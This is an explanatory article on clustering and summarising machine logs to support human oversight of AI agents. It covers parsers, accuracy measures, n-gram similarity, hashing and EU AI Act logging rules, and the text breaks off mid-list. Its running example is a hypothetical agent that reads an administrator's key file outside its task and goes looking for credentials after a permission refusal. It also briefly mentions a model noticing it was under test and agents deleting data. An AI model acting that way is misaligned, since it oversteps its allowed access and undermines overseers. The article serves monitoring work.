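# Automated Clustering and Summarisation of Machine Logs for Human Oversight of AI Systems

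## What machine logs record and why they are grouped

Log clustering automatically sorts machine records into groups of similar entries, and log summarisation automatically writes a short account of them. Engineers developed such methods to find faults in large computer systems, which produce more text than anyone can read. Researchers now also apply them to AI agents, systems in which a language model pursues a goal by repeatedly calling tools, such as a file reader or a command line, until it stops. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that an agent can take several consequential steps before a person notices. They list activity logs, alongside agent identifiers and real-time monitoring, as a way for others to learn what agents do.

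Almost all of these methods compare text, but a person who oversees an agent wants to know about its behaviour. Two logs can be similar in text but not in behaviour, or the reverse. The main question about the approach is therefore how well similar text indicates similar behaviour.

### Log lines, templates and runs

A log line is one recorded message from a program, usually a time, a source and some text. In an ordinary program, the programmer writes the wording in a logging statement in the source code, and the program prints a line each time it reaches that statement. The statement typically combines a fixed part, called the template, with parameters, which are values that can change each time. For example, *Plug it and Play on Logs* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) splits the message "creating device node /udev/vcs7" into the template `creating device node [*]`, where `[*]` marks the slot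 for a value, and the parameter `/udev/vcs7`.

Five invented lines, shown without their times and sources, will serve as the running example:

- A: `read file /work/data/a.csv ok 1042 bytes`
- B: `read file /work/data/b.csv ok 998 bytes`
- C: `read file /home/admin/keys.txt ok 411 bytes`
- D: `run shell cat /home/admin/keys.txt exit 0`
- E: `read file /work/data/c.csv failed permission denied`

Suppose these lines come from an agent whose task is to analyse the data files in `/work/data`. Lines A and B are expected. Line C has the same wording, but the file holds an administrator's keys. Line D records the agent reading that same file through the command line (`cat` prints a file's contents, and exit code 0 means success). Line E records that the operating system refused access to a third data file. A reviewer would want C and D grouped together, separate from A and B.

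A run is all the log lines from one task, session or agent execution. A line is often more informative when read with the rest of its run. If a line recording a refusal comes shortly before one recording access to credentials in the same run, a reviewer might suspect that the agent went looking for credentials because it was refused. The same two lines from unrelated runs would give no reason for that suspicion.

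Ordinary logs are already hard to read at scale. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on log analysis with language models, describes them as semi-structured, produced in large volumes and always changing, because each software update can alter the messages. The lines that would explain a failure are often rare and surrounded by routine ones. Engineers still search by keyword, which fails when the wording changes. Grouping is attractive because it may reduce a million routine lines to a few hundred templates, which a person can look through.

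### How an agent's transcript differs

A transcript records an agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' replies during a run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides this material into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task instructions, the list of tools and any standing instructions to the model. During execution, the model writes text, often including its reasoning, and usually calls a tool. It then receives the result and writes again. Execution can take a handful of calls or thousands of steps. The outputs are the final answer and, in a test, the grading of that answer.

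*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, distinguishes the structured frame of an agent's record from its largely unstructured contents. The recording software fixes the frame, which is as regular as any program's log and shows which step called which, what type of step it was and which model ran. The contents are user questions, retrieved documents and the model's own messages.

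A program has a finite stock of logging statements, so its messages come in a limited number of kinds, which an algorithm may be able to recover. An AI model composes each message afresh and can announce the same intention in any number of ways, so there is no fixed list of kinds to recover. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, met this problem when they looked for refusals in the transcripts of cybersecurity exercises. They built a simple scanner, meaning an automated search of transcripts for a specified signal, around the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and it found a few cases. When they then read transcripts by hand, they found clear refusals with no obvious keyword in them, and the phrasing varied between generations of models.

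Line D mixes the two kinds of text. The tool's software wrote the frame, `run shell ... exit 0`, and the model wrote the command in the middle. That command is formally a parameter, like the byte count in line A, but it contains everything a reviewer would care about, since a different command in the same slot could delete a folder.

Transcripts are also long. Dubois and colleagues' exercises comprised 40 tasks with ten attempts at each, and every attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process and generate). The whole set could therefore have used up to a billion tokens, though actual use may have been well below that. Pass/fail scores are quicker to read, but they don't show why an attempt failed. Kirgis and colleagues observe that a coding agent gets the same failing score whether it made a small syntax error or deleted an entire branch of a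 project's history.

### From raw records to a reviewer

The usual process has seven steps: collect, mask, group, count, flag, summarise, and review. Each step discards some of the material. Ma and colleagues note that some systems skip template extraction and work on nearly raw text.

Information lost during collection, the first stage, is the hardest to recover. In the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, agents' records commonly include inputs, results and timings. They less often include the agent's reasoning and the permissions under which it acted, and later software can only infer these when they are missing. Recording software inside the agent's framework captures rich context, but only from the parts that someone has equipped for recording. Probes at an outer boundary, such as the operating system, can capture activity that the framework misses, but have trouble linking it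 to a particular agent's step. For the five lines, such a probe could record the opening of `keys.txt` behind both C and D, regardless of what the agent's own log contained.

People also leave material out on purpose. Chan and colleagues mention that a deployer, the organisation that operates an agent and offers it to users, may choose not to store inputs to protect privacy. Dubois and colleagues filtered out empty and incomplete runs before their analysis. Such filtering is sensible for measuring a model's performance but risky for oversight, because a run that broke off halfway may be the one that someone needs to read.

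Masking replaces values such as numbers, addresses and paths with placeholders. The five lines become:

- A, B and C: `read file [*] ok [*] bytes`
- D: `run shell cat [*] exit [*]`
- E: `read file [*] failed permission denied`

The software has now discarded file names and sizes, which were the only difference between C and the two harmless lines. A path can also matter in less obvious ways. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents comply with harmful requests, error messages exposed a folder path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in a test. Dubois and colleagues report that researchers discovered this only later. Masking all paths would have hidden the clue from anyone who read only the masked text. Keeping the original line next to the masked one prevents this and takes little effort.

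Grouping puts lines with the same or similar masked text into one cluster and discards any remaining differences between them. Exact matching gives three clusters here. Looser matching copes better with variation but can merge lines that record different events. Qin and colleagues give the example of "Opening file, done" and "Closing file, done", which share two of their three words, so an algorithm that requires half the words to match will merge them. A merge error places different behaviours in one cluster, as happens when C is grouped with A and B. A split error places the same behaviour in several clusters, as happens with C and D, which both read the key file but are in different clusters.

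Counting turns the clusters into numbers, here three, one and one. It discards order and timing, so a reader can no longer see the suspicious sequence of E followed by C.

Flagging uses a rule to pick out what deserves attention. For example, the rule "flag any template that occurs once" flags D and E but not C. An anomaly is a line or run that departs from a stated model of what is usual. It need not be harmful; E is probably an ordinary mistake in file permissions. Unflagged entries remain in storage, but in practice few people will open them.

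Summarising discards most of the remaining wording. A summary of the five lines might read, "The agent read three files, ran one shell command and met one permission error." This is accurate but omits the key file. A language model can also add statements that the input doesn't support. Ma and colleagues list these hallucinations among the risks of using language models in this work, because they can mislead the people who respond to an incident.

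During review, a person chooses which records to open and misses whatever is in the rest. Dubois and colleagues advise reading some transcripts in full, reading only the start and end of others to get through more of them, and sampling more from rare categories. All of this depends on the earlier steps having kept each summary linked to the original log lines, so that a reviewer who doubts the sentence about three files can open the cluster and find `/home/admin/keys.txt` in the original line.

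### Precision, recall and F1

Three measures describe how well an automatic method finds what it should. Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 runs, and in 20 of them the agent read a file outside its work folder. A scanner flags 25 runs, of which 15 contain the behaviour and 10 are false alarms. It misses the other 5 runs that contain the behaviour.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct: 15 / 25 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the items sought that the method found: 15 / 20 = 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

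F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Accuracy, the share of all runs classified correctly, is a poor measure of a scanner when the behaviour is rare. This scanner classifies 985 of 1,000 runs correctly. A scanner that never flags anything would classify 980 correctly, but its recall would be zero. At the other extreme, a scanner that flags every run has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.02.

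F1 weighs false alarms and misses equally, but an overseer may care more about one than the other. Kirgis and colleagues discuss the search for cases in which a coding agent deleted a database. Such cases are rare, so a person can easily check each alarm by hand, and the search should put avoiding misses first, giving up some precision for recall. Recall is also harder to measure, because someone has to read the runs that the scanner did not flag, or at least a sample of them, to learn about the 5 it missed. For the five lines, if the reviewer is looking for C and D, the rule that flagged D and E scores one half on precision, recall and F1.

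### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

European Union law will require such records for some AI systems. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, places its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in its Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in products covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Whether an AI agent is high-risk depends on its use.

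Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring once the system is on the market and in use. For remote biometric identification, they must cover at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 19, on the same site, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, gives the same minimum for deployers. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, which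 includes understanding their limits, interpreting their output and being able to override or stop them.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The rules will cover systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

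Article 12 specifies what the logs must make possible, but not how people should read them. Whether the usual logs are sufficient is disputed. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures then come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. If that is right, no grouping method could find those failures in the logs that most systems now keep.

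## Grouping log lines by template

Masking works well for values with a recognisable form, such as numbers and addresses, but it can miss values that look like ordinary words, such as `bob` in `user bob logged in`. Log parsers are programs that identify which words of a line belong to the template and which are parameters, usually by comparing many lines. This also groups the lines, since lines with the same template go together.

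### SLCT and frequent words

An early parser, SLCT (Simple Logfile Clustering Tool), relies on counting words. Vaarandi (2003), in *A Data Clustering Algorithm for Mining Patterns From Event Logs*, examined six large log files before designing it. A mail server's log had 7.7 million lines and 1.7 million different words. About half of the words occurred only once, and just 627 occurred at least once per 1,000 lines. The frequent words tended to appear together, because a logging statement prints the same fixed wording every time. Frequent words are therefore probably part of a template, and rare words are probably parameters.

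SLCT has three steps:

1. It counts each word together with its position in the line, and keeps those that occur at least N times. The user chooses N, the support threshold.
2. It goes through the log again and notes which frequent words each line contains, and where. Each combination is a candidate pattern, and SLCT counts the lines that produce it.
3. It reports every candidate with at least N lines as a cluster.

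With N = 3, the frequent words in the five example lines are `read` in first position and `file` in second (four lines each), and `ok` in fourth and `bytes` in sixth (three lines each). Lines A, B and C all produce the candidate `read file [*] ok [*] bytes`, which becomes a cluster because it has three lines. The only frequent words in line E are `read` and `file`, a combination that no other line produces, and D has no frequent words. SLCT leaves both as outliers. With N = 4, only `read` and `file` are frequent, so E joins A, B and C in one cluster.

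Vaarandi considers the outliers valuable because they may include faults that nobody has seen before. But SLCT doesn't sort them. If N is 1,000, a failure that occurred 900 times is left among the outliers with one that occurred once. C and D also share one word, the path of the key file, but SLCT counts it as two different words because it is the third word of C and the fourth of D.

Counting positions this way is fast. On a log of 180 kilobytes with a support threshold of 5%, Vaarandi's algorithm, SLCT, took 2 seconds. A version based on Apriori, a standard method that builds frequent combinations one item at a time, took 145 seconds. However, SLCT has to read the whole log more than once, so it cannot group lines as they arrive.

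### Drain, step by step

He, Zhu and colleagues (2017) designed Drain, a parser for logs that arrive continuously. They cite a large service that can write 120 to 200 million lines an hour, and systems to which developers add hundreds of logging statements a month. Drain processes one line at a time and updates its templates as it goes. Comparing each new line with every known template would be slow, so Drain first uses a tree to narrow the candidates.

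Before log lines enter the tree, the user can mask parts of them with a few search patterns. He et al. needed at most two patterns per dataset. The worked example leaves this step out.

The first layer of the tree sorts lines by their number of words, assuming that lines with the same template usually have the same length. All five example lines have six words. The next layer sorts them by their first word, because the opening words of a line are usually fixed. Lines A, B, C and E go to the branch `read`, and D goes to the branch `run`. Any word that contains a digit goes to a shared wildcard branch. Otherwise, messages such as "120 bytes received" would create a new branch for every number.

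At the end of each branch is a list of groups, and each group has a template. Drain compares the new line with each of these templates, position by position:

similarity = positions with the same word / words in the line

It then picks the group with the highest similarity. If that similarity is at least equal to a threshold, the line joins the group, and Drain writes `[*]` into the template wherever the two differ. If not, the line starts a new group and becomes its template. With a threshold of 0.5, the five lines go as follows:

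| Line | Template for comparison | Matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none yet | – | starts a group |
| B | `read file /work/data/a.csv ok 1042 bytes` | 4 of 6 | joins A; template becomes `read file [*] ok [*] bytes` |
| C | `read file [*] ok [*] bytes` | 4 of 6 | joins A and B |
| D | none under `run` | – | starts a group |
| E | `read file [*] ok [*] bytes` | 2 of 6 | starts a group |

The groups are {A, B, C}, {D} and {E}. Drain never compares D with C because they begin with different words. The template of D's group is line D itself, including the path, because a single line doesn't show which of its words can vary.

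The threshold sets how similar lines must be to share a group. At 0.3, E joins A, B and C with a similarity of 0.33. The template then becomes `read file [*] [*] [*] [*]`, which covers both successful reads and refusals. At 0.7, B and C are no longer grouped because their similarity is only 0.67, and all five lines stay separate. Every value from 0.34 to 0.66 gives the same three groups, but a user who doesn't yet know the log can't tell where such a range lies. He et al. set the threshold separately for each of their five datasets and used 0.3 for three of them. *DeepParse* (2026), which presents a newer parser, ran the widely used version Drain3 at 0.4.

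Users can also make the tree deeper, so that it sorts by more opening words. If it sorted the unmasked lines by their first three words, A, B and C would go into separate branches, because the third word is the path, which differs in each line. Masking the paths prevents this, but it also makes E more similar to the others. If the placeholder counts as an ordinary word, E matches the template of A, B and C at 3 of 6 positions and joins them at a threshold of 0.5. A threshold that works for unmasked lines can therefore cause merge errors after masking.

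In their own tests, He and colleagues measured how well Drain kept pairs of lines with the same template together and other pairs apart. Its F1 was between 0.84 and 0.99 on the five datasets. Drain parsed 11 million lines from HDFS, a distributed file system, in five and a half minutes. *A Directed Acyclic Graph Approach to Online Log Parsing* (2018) describes a later version that needs no settings in advance and reports the highest accuracy on all 11 datasets. *System Log Parsing* (2022), a survey, treats Drain as the typical tree-based parser and lists several related parsers, including one whose tree changes shape as new lines arrive.

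### Spell and IPLoM

Because Drain compares words by position, a space in a file name can cause a split error. If the agent reads a file called `my notes.csv`, the space gives the line seven words instead of six, so Drain sends it to a different branch and starts a new group.

Spell, a slightly older parser, compares lines by their longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The line about `my notes.csv` and line A share the series `read`, `file`, `ok`, `bytes`, despite the extra word. For two lines of m words, the number of steps grows with m², compared with m for Drain. In the tests by He and colleagues, Spell took about twice as long as Drain on the HDFS log and had an F1 of 0.87, against Drain's 0.99. They attribute Spell's errors to merging lines with different templates. The longest common subsequence of C and D is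 the path, which is only one word of six.

IPLoM divides the whole log into groups in three successive steps. On HDFS it matched Drain in accuracy and speed. But it has to hold all the lines in memory, so it may fail on very large logs and cannot work on a stream.

### How to score a parser

To score a parser, researchers compare its output with templates that people have written by hand. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation for Log Parsing Techniques*, use four measures, which have since become common:

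- Grouping accuracy (GA) is the share of lines in a correct group. A group is correct only if it contains all the lines with a given true template and no others.
- Parsing accuracy (PA) is the share of lines in which the parser labelled every word correctly as template or parameter.
- The F1 of grouping accuracy (FGA) counts templates instead of lines. If the parser produces P groups, C of them are correct and there are T true templates, precision is C/P and recall is C/T. This gives FGA = 2C / (P + T).
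- The F1 of template accuracy (FTA) uses the same formula, but with a different test for C. All lines in a group must share one true template, and the parser must have written that template word for word.

Suppose the true templates of the five lines are `read file [*] ok [*] bytes`, `run shell [*] exit [*]` and `read file [*] failed permission denied`. With a threshold of 0.5, Drain groups every line correctly, so GA and FGA are both 1. But it leaves the parameters of D and E in their templates, so only three of the five lines are parsed correctly (PA = 0.6) and only one of the three templates has the right wording (FTA = 0.33).

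With a threshold of 0.3, E joins A, B and C. One misplaced line makes the whole group incorrect, so all four lines count as wrong and GA falls to 0.2. One of the two groups is still correct, so FGA is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4.

GA and PA give each line the same weight, which is a problem when a few templates produce most of the log. For example, a log of 100,000 lines might have 100 true templates, with a routine "still running" message accounting for 95,000 lines and the other 99 templates sharing the remaining 5,000. A parser that groups the routine message correctly and gets everything else wrong has a GA of 0.95. If it produces 100 groups, its FGA is 0.01. The 5,000 misgrouped lines may include every error message and every refused request.

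GA and FGA can differ almost as much in real results. Qin and colleagues ran Drain on the log of OpenStack, a cloud platform, and measured a GA of 0.752 and an FGA of 0.007. The log has 48 true templates so, by the formula above, an FGA that low means Drain produced more than 200 groups, possibly thousands. This is probably partly because Drain assumes that the first word of a line is fixed, whereas about 44% of OpenStack's lines share a template that begins with a parameter. A reviewer who knew only the GA would expect a short, mostly reliable list of templates.

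### What Loghub-2.0 changed

For years, researchers tested parsers on Loghub-2k, a collection with 2,000 hand-labelled lines from each of 16 systems. Jiang and colleagues suspected it was too easy, because parsers that did well on it performed less well in real use. They built Loghub-2.0, which has 14 datasets that average 3.6 million lines and 249 templates each, up from an average of 82 templates in Loghub-2k.

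There were too many lines to label one by one, so the team first used software to sort them into rough groups. Five annotators then wrote the templates for each group. All five agreed on about 93% of the templates before they discussed the rest. Some labelling decisions are a matter of judgement, such as whether the user name `root` is a parameter. The annotators also worked without the source code, so some errors probably remain.

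Template frequencies are much more uneven in the larger logs. In the log of Spark, a data-processing system, only a tenth of the templates occur more than 10,000 times each, but they make up most of the 16 million lines.

Jiang and colleagues then tested 15 parsers, including SLCT, Drain, Spell, IPLoM and Logram, which counts n-grams. More than half could not finish every dataset within 12 hours per dataset. Every parser's template-level scores fell. Drain's average FGA, the best on the old collection at 0.75, dropped to about 0.55. LogPPT, a parser built on a small language model, fell from about 0.64 to 0.5 in FTA. By default it learns from 32 labelled examples, and many of the old datasets had fewer than 32 templates, so its training examples could cover nearly all of them.

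Jiang and colleagues found that the parsers grouped the rarest tenth of templates better than the most frequent tenth. LogPPT's grouping scores were close to 0.95 on the rare templates and below 0.5 on the frequent ones. A group of three lines is easier to get completely right than a group of a million. But the parsers were worse at separating template from parameter in rare lines, because they had fewer examples to compare. A reviewer may well find a rare event in its own group, but under a misleading template.

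Parsers did worst on lines with many parameters. On lines with none, Drain scored above 0.95 on all four measures. On lines with five or more, the best of the five parsers whose results the paper shows had an average FGA of 0.16, and the others scored 0.03 or less. Records of tool calls with many arguments would also have many parameters.

### Parsers of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has gone in two directions: better statistics, and language models that can recognise a parameter from its meaning.

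Qin and colleagues' parser, PIPLUP, is purely statistical. It sorts lines by a fixed word anywhere in the line, which avoids Drain's difficulty with OpenStack. Its matching threshold depends on line length. A six-word line must match at more than two thirds of its positions, so PIPLUP would keep the masked version of line E, which matches at 3 of 6, separate from the successful reads.

PIPLUP also avoids merging "Opening file, done" and "Closing file, done", which a threshold of one half would merge. If a group contains only two versions of a line, PIPLUP keeps both as separate templates. When a third version appears, it treats the words that differ as a parameter. This fails when a real parameter has only two values. In one log, two lines differed only in the number of a failed task, and PIPLUP gave each its own template.

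Parsers based on language models include LogBatcher and LUNAR. Both sort the lines into groups, then send samples from each group to the model, which returns a template. *CelerLog* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with simpler software. When the lines in a group contain different values, the software compares them position by position and marks whatever varies as a parameter. Only groups without such variation go to the model, because a comparison cannot reveal their parameters. The model must list the parameters, and the software checks that each one occurs in the line. If the model's answer is unusable, CelerLog keeps the original line as the template.

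Both teams tested their parsers on the 14 datasets of Loghub-2.0. The language-model parsers ran on GPT-3.5 in the test by Qin and colleagues and on GPT-5.2 in the test by Shan and colleagues. The scores and times are averages per dataset:

| Test | Parser | GA | PA | FGA | FTA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Drain | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 161 |
| | PIPLUP | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 226 |
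| | LogBatcher | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 916 |
| | LUNAR | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 3,533 |
| Shan and colleagues | Drain | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 90 |
| | LogBatcher | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 477 |
| | LUNAR | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 1,126 |
| | CelerLog | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 60 |

The times come from different computers, so they can only be compared within each test. Each team tested its own parser, so neither test is independent.

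A language model does not seem necessary for grouping alone. PIPLUP comes within 0.02 of LUNAR on both grouping measures and is about 16 times faster. The model helps more with the wording of the templates, where LUNAR leads by about 0.1. LUNAR's FGA was lower with a newer model, at 0.82 with GPT-5.2 compared with 0.91 with GPT-3.5. Drain's averages are the same in both tests, so the datasets are unlikely to explain the drop, but the two teams may have run LUNAR differently.

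Shan and colleagues also tested CelerLog without its language model, which handles only 1.3% of the lines on average. The effect again depended on the measure. GA barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.91, but FGA fell from 0.87 to 0.68 and FTA from 0.77 to 0.47. Judged by GA alone, the model would seem barely worth using. The team also tried using the model more, by sending it samples of the easy groups instead of comparing the lines within each group. PA then fell from 0.88 to 0.62, mainly because the model marked the wrong words as parameters.

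CelerLog averaged 60 seconds on eight processor cores. On one core it took 110 seconds, slightly longer than Drain. Times also varied widely between logs. On the largest, with 16.6 million lines, CelerLog took 105 seconds and Drain took 513. On a Linux log with only 24,000 lines but 338 templates, CelerLog took 19 seconds and Drain took 0.6.

Sending logs to a commercial model also puts privacy at risk. Qin and colleagues report that practitioners regard network addresses, host names and file paths as the most sensitive information in logs, and that host names and paths are hard to mask reliably. LibreLog offers an alternative by running a small open model on the user's own hardware. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, it had a GA of 0.90 and an FTA of 0.68, but took about 25 minutes per dataset on a powerful graphics processor.

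### Limiting the number of model calls

Asking a language model about every line of a large log would be too slow and expensive, so most parsers of this kind keep a cache of the templates they have found so far. The parser checks each new line against the cache and sends it to the model only if no stored template matches.

In the five-line example, line A goes to the model because the cache is empty, and the model returns the template `read file [*] ok [*] bytes`. B and C match this template, so they need no call. D and E each need one. The total is three calls, and it would still be three if the log grew to five million lines of the same three kinds. The number of calls depends on the number of templates, which in Loghub-2.0 is thousands of times smaller than the number of lines.

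*MicLog* (2026) describes a cache with two stages. The parser first looks for an exact copy of the line among recently processed lines, which is very quick. If there is none, it compares the line with its stored templates. If no template matches, it calls the model and adds the new template to the cache.

A cache can also preserve mistakes. If the model produced the template `read file [*]` for line A, and the wildcard could stand for several words, line E and every later refusal would also match it and never reach the model. *Small is Beautiful* (2026) presents a parser that tries to catch such errors by correcting each new template before storing it, then comparing it with all the existing ones and merging those that belong together. Even a correct template keeps lines from the model. For example, line C matches the template of A and B, so the model would not receive it, though it might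 have recognised `keys.txt` as sensitive.

Sorting log lines before calling the language model saves more calls and tokens. CelerLog made 34 calls per dataset on average and used about 12,000 tokens, while LUNAR made more than 370 calls and used about 208,000 tokens.

The model can also be used before the lines arrive. In *DeepParse*, it writes the search patterns for masking, and a conventional parser handles the rest of the parsing. The tests used the 2,000-line datasets of Loghub-2k, so they are weak evidence of performance on large logs. *LLM-SrcLog* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes the templates from the program's source code before the program runs. It traces how the program assembles each message, and a language model then separates the fixed wording from the parameters. At run time the parser only has to match lines against these templates, which Sun and colleagues found to be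 about 1,000 times faster than calling a model for each line.

Some messages have no template in the available source code, because they come from outside libraries whose code is unavailable or consist entirely of text that the program receives while running, such as an error description. Sun and colleagues pass these lines to Drain3. Their approach could supply templates for the messages that an AI agent's tools print, but neither source code nor a cache would help much with the model's own messages, which follow no fixed templates.

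## Comparing text with n-grams and hashes

Text without templates, such as an AI model's own messages, requires a more general method. Software can cut each text into short, overlapping pieces and measure how many pieces two texts share. This works for single lines and long documents, but comparing every pair in a large collection takes too long. Engineers therefore add hashing, which turns each text into one or more short numbers, so that software can find likely matches without comparing every pair.

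### N-grams and Jaccard similarity

An n-gram is a series of n consecutive items, such as characters, words or events. With words and n = 2, line A contains five n-grams: `read file`, `file /work/data/a.csv`, `/work/data/a.csv ok`, `ok 1042` and `1042 bytes`.

The Jaccard similarity of two sets of n-grams is the number of items they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

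The similarity ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Line B also has five word pairs, but shares only `read file` with line A. The two lines have nine different pairs in total, so their similarity is 1/9, or 0.11. Masking the paths and numbers raises it to 1. Comparing A with C gives the same two values, so word pairs don't distinguish the key file from the data files, with or without masking.

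Character n-grams also pick up similarities within words. Counting spaces as characters, line A has 38 different three-character n-grams and line B has 37. They share 29 out of 46, a similarity of 0.63. The other lines compare as follows:

| Lines | Word pairs | Word pairs after masking | Three-character n-grams, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.11 | 1 | 0.63 |
| A and C | 0.11 | 1 | 0.23 |
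| A and E | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Grouping all lines whose character n-grams have a similarity of at least 0.3 produces the groups {A, B, E} and {C, D}. This puts the two lines that read the key file in a group of their own, which neither SLCT nor Drain did, but only because the path makes up almost half of each line. The comparison uses only the characters in a line, not what the command does. If the agent had deleted the key file with `run shell rm /home/admin/keys.txt exit 0`, that line would have a similarity of 0.79 to line D. Any threshold low enough to group the two reads would also group reading the keys with deleting them.

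Jaccard similarity is low when one text is much longer than the other, even if the longer one contains all of the shorter one. If a file with 200 different n-grams appears in full inside an agent's message with 10,000, their similarity is only 0.02. Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* therefore defines a second measure, containment, which divides the number of shared n-grams by the number in the first text alone. The containment of the file in the message is 1, so containment is the better measure for checking whether an agent copied a confidential file into its answer.

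### Choosing n

A small n makes different texts look similar, but a large n hides real similarities. With single words, lines A and B share four of eight items, so their similarity is 0.5. It falls to 0.11 with pairs and to 0 with series of three words, because every such series in these lines includes a path or a file size.

Comparing single words ignores their order. The lines `copied a.csv to b.csv` and `copied b.csv to a.csv` contain the same four words, so their similarity is 1 although they record opposite events. Comparing word pairs gives a similarity of 0. But as Broder points out, changing one word affects up to n of the n-grams, so with a large n, small edits change the similarity a lot.

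Sets also ignore repetition, whatever the value of n. Repeating a warning forty times in a text adds no new n-grams to the set, except any that run from one copy into the text next to it. Broder suggests numbering repeated n-grams so that the first and second occurrences count as different items. This keeps more information but takes more work.

The right n depends on the length of the texts. Henzinger's *Combinatorial Algorithms for Web Search Engines* gives ten words as the usual setting for web pages, but every example line is shorter than that. Tools for logs use one to three words.

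### Logram: telling fixed words from parameters

*Logram* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses n-gram counts to parse log lines. Like SLCT, it relies on frequency, but it counts series of two and three words instead of single words in fixed positions. A single value can easily recur by chance, while longer series would nearly always include a parameter and so be unique.

It first builds a dictionary of these n-grams and how often each occurs in the log. It then takes each line in turn:

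1. It looks up the line's three-word n-grams and keeps the rare ones.
2. It splits those into word pairs and again keeps the rare ones.
3. It marks a word as a parameter if the word belongs to two rare pairs, one that ends with it and one that begins with it.

In the paper's example line, `Found block rdd_42_20 locally`, the pair `Found block` occurs four times, while `block rdd_42_20` and `rdd_42_20 locally` occur once each. Only `rdd_42_20` is in both rare pairs, so it is the parameter. The first and last words of a line have a neighbour on only one side, so Logram also pairs them with the end of the previous line and the start of the next. Logram sets the threshold for "rare" automatically by looking for a break between the low counts of parameters and the high counts of fixed wording.

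In line A, this rule would make Logram treat `ok` as a parameter and remove the word that records success from the template. The word stands between two parameters, so both `/work/data/a.csv ok` and `ok 1042` would be rare in a long log with varied files and sizes. Masking the file size beforehand prevents this, because `ok [*]` is a frequent pair.

Dai and colleagues tested parsers on the 16 small datasets of Loghub-2k, where parsers tend to score higher than on large logs. They checked by hand whether each parser had labelled every word of a line correctly. Logram did so for 82.5% of lines on average and Drain for 74.8%, but accuracy varied widely between logs. On the log from Hadoop, a data-processing system, Logram scored 96.5% and Drain 54.5%. On the OpenStack log, Logram scored 54.5% and the best of the other parsers 75.9%. Logram had the highest score on the Linux log, but it was only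 46%. In a speed test on five logs, Logram was 1.8 to 5.1 times faster than the next-fastest parser.

Some of Logram's errors came from values that never change. Lines in Apache web server logs often include the path of a settings file, and because the path is always the same, Logram treated it as fixed text. Other errors came from values printed with no space separating them from the fixed text, or from masking that replaced only part of a longer value.

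Dai and colleagues also tested how much of a log the dictionary needs. On the Spark log, a dictionary built from the first 5% of lines gave the same result as the full one for 95.5% of lines. In nine of 14 logs, less than 30% of the log was enough to match the full dictionary's results on 90% of lines. But in the Linux log, many messages about Bluetooth and memory problems first appear about a third of the way through, and the early dictionary worked poorly on them. A dictionary built from an agent's past runs would probably have the same weakness after the agent received a new tool.

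### Exact fingerprints

A hash function turns a text of any length into a fixed-length number called its fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, so software can group identical texts by looking up their fingerprints instead of comparing the texts. With an ordinary hash function, changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint.

For the masked example lines, the groups are again {A, B, C}, {D} and {E}. Grouping by fingerprint takes one calculation and one lookup per line, and for ordinary logs it removes most of the repetition. *Delog* (2019), a paper on a log-filtering system, reports that the number of different lines after masking is typically less than 0.1% of the original number, which would be fewer than a thousand for a log of a million lines.

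Two different texts can share a fingerprint by accident, but longer fingerprints make this very unlikely. For N different texts and fingerprints of m bits, the expected number of accidental matches is about N²/2^(m+1). For a million different lines, that is about 116 matches with 32-bit fingerprints and about 0.00000003 with 64-bit fingerprints.

Almost all merge errors therefore come from the masking, as with line C. Split errors are common because any value that masking misses, such as a user name, creates a new group. Finding texts that are similar but not identical requires a different kind of hash.

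### MinHash

MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts from short lists of numbers, so the full sets of n-grams are no longer necessary. Broder developed the idea for web pages, many of which are copies or near-copies of others. In its common form it works as follows:

1. A hash function gives every n-gram in the text a number that is effectively random.
2. The software keeps only the smallest of these numbers.
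3. It repeats this with k different hash functions. The k smallest numbers form the text's signature.

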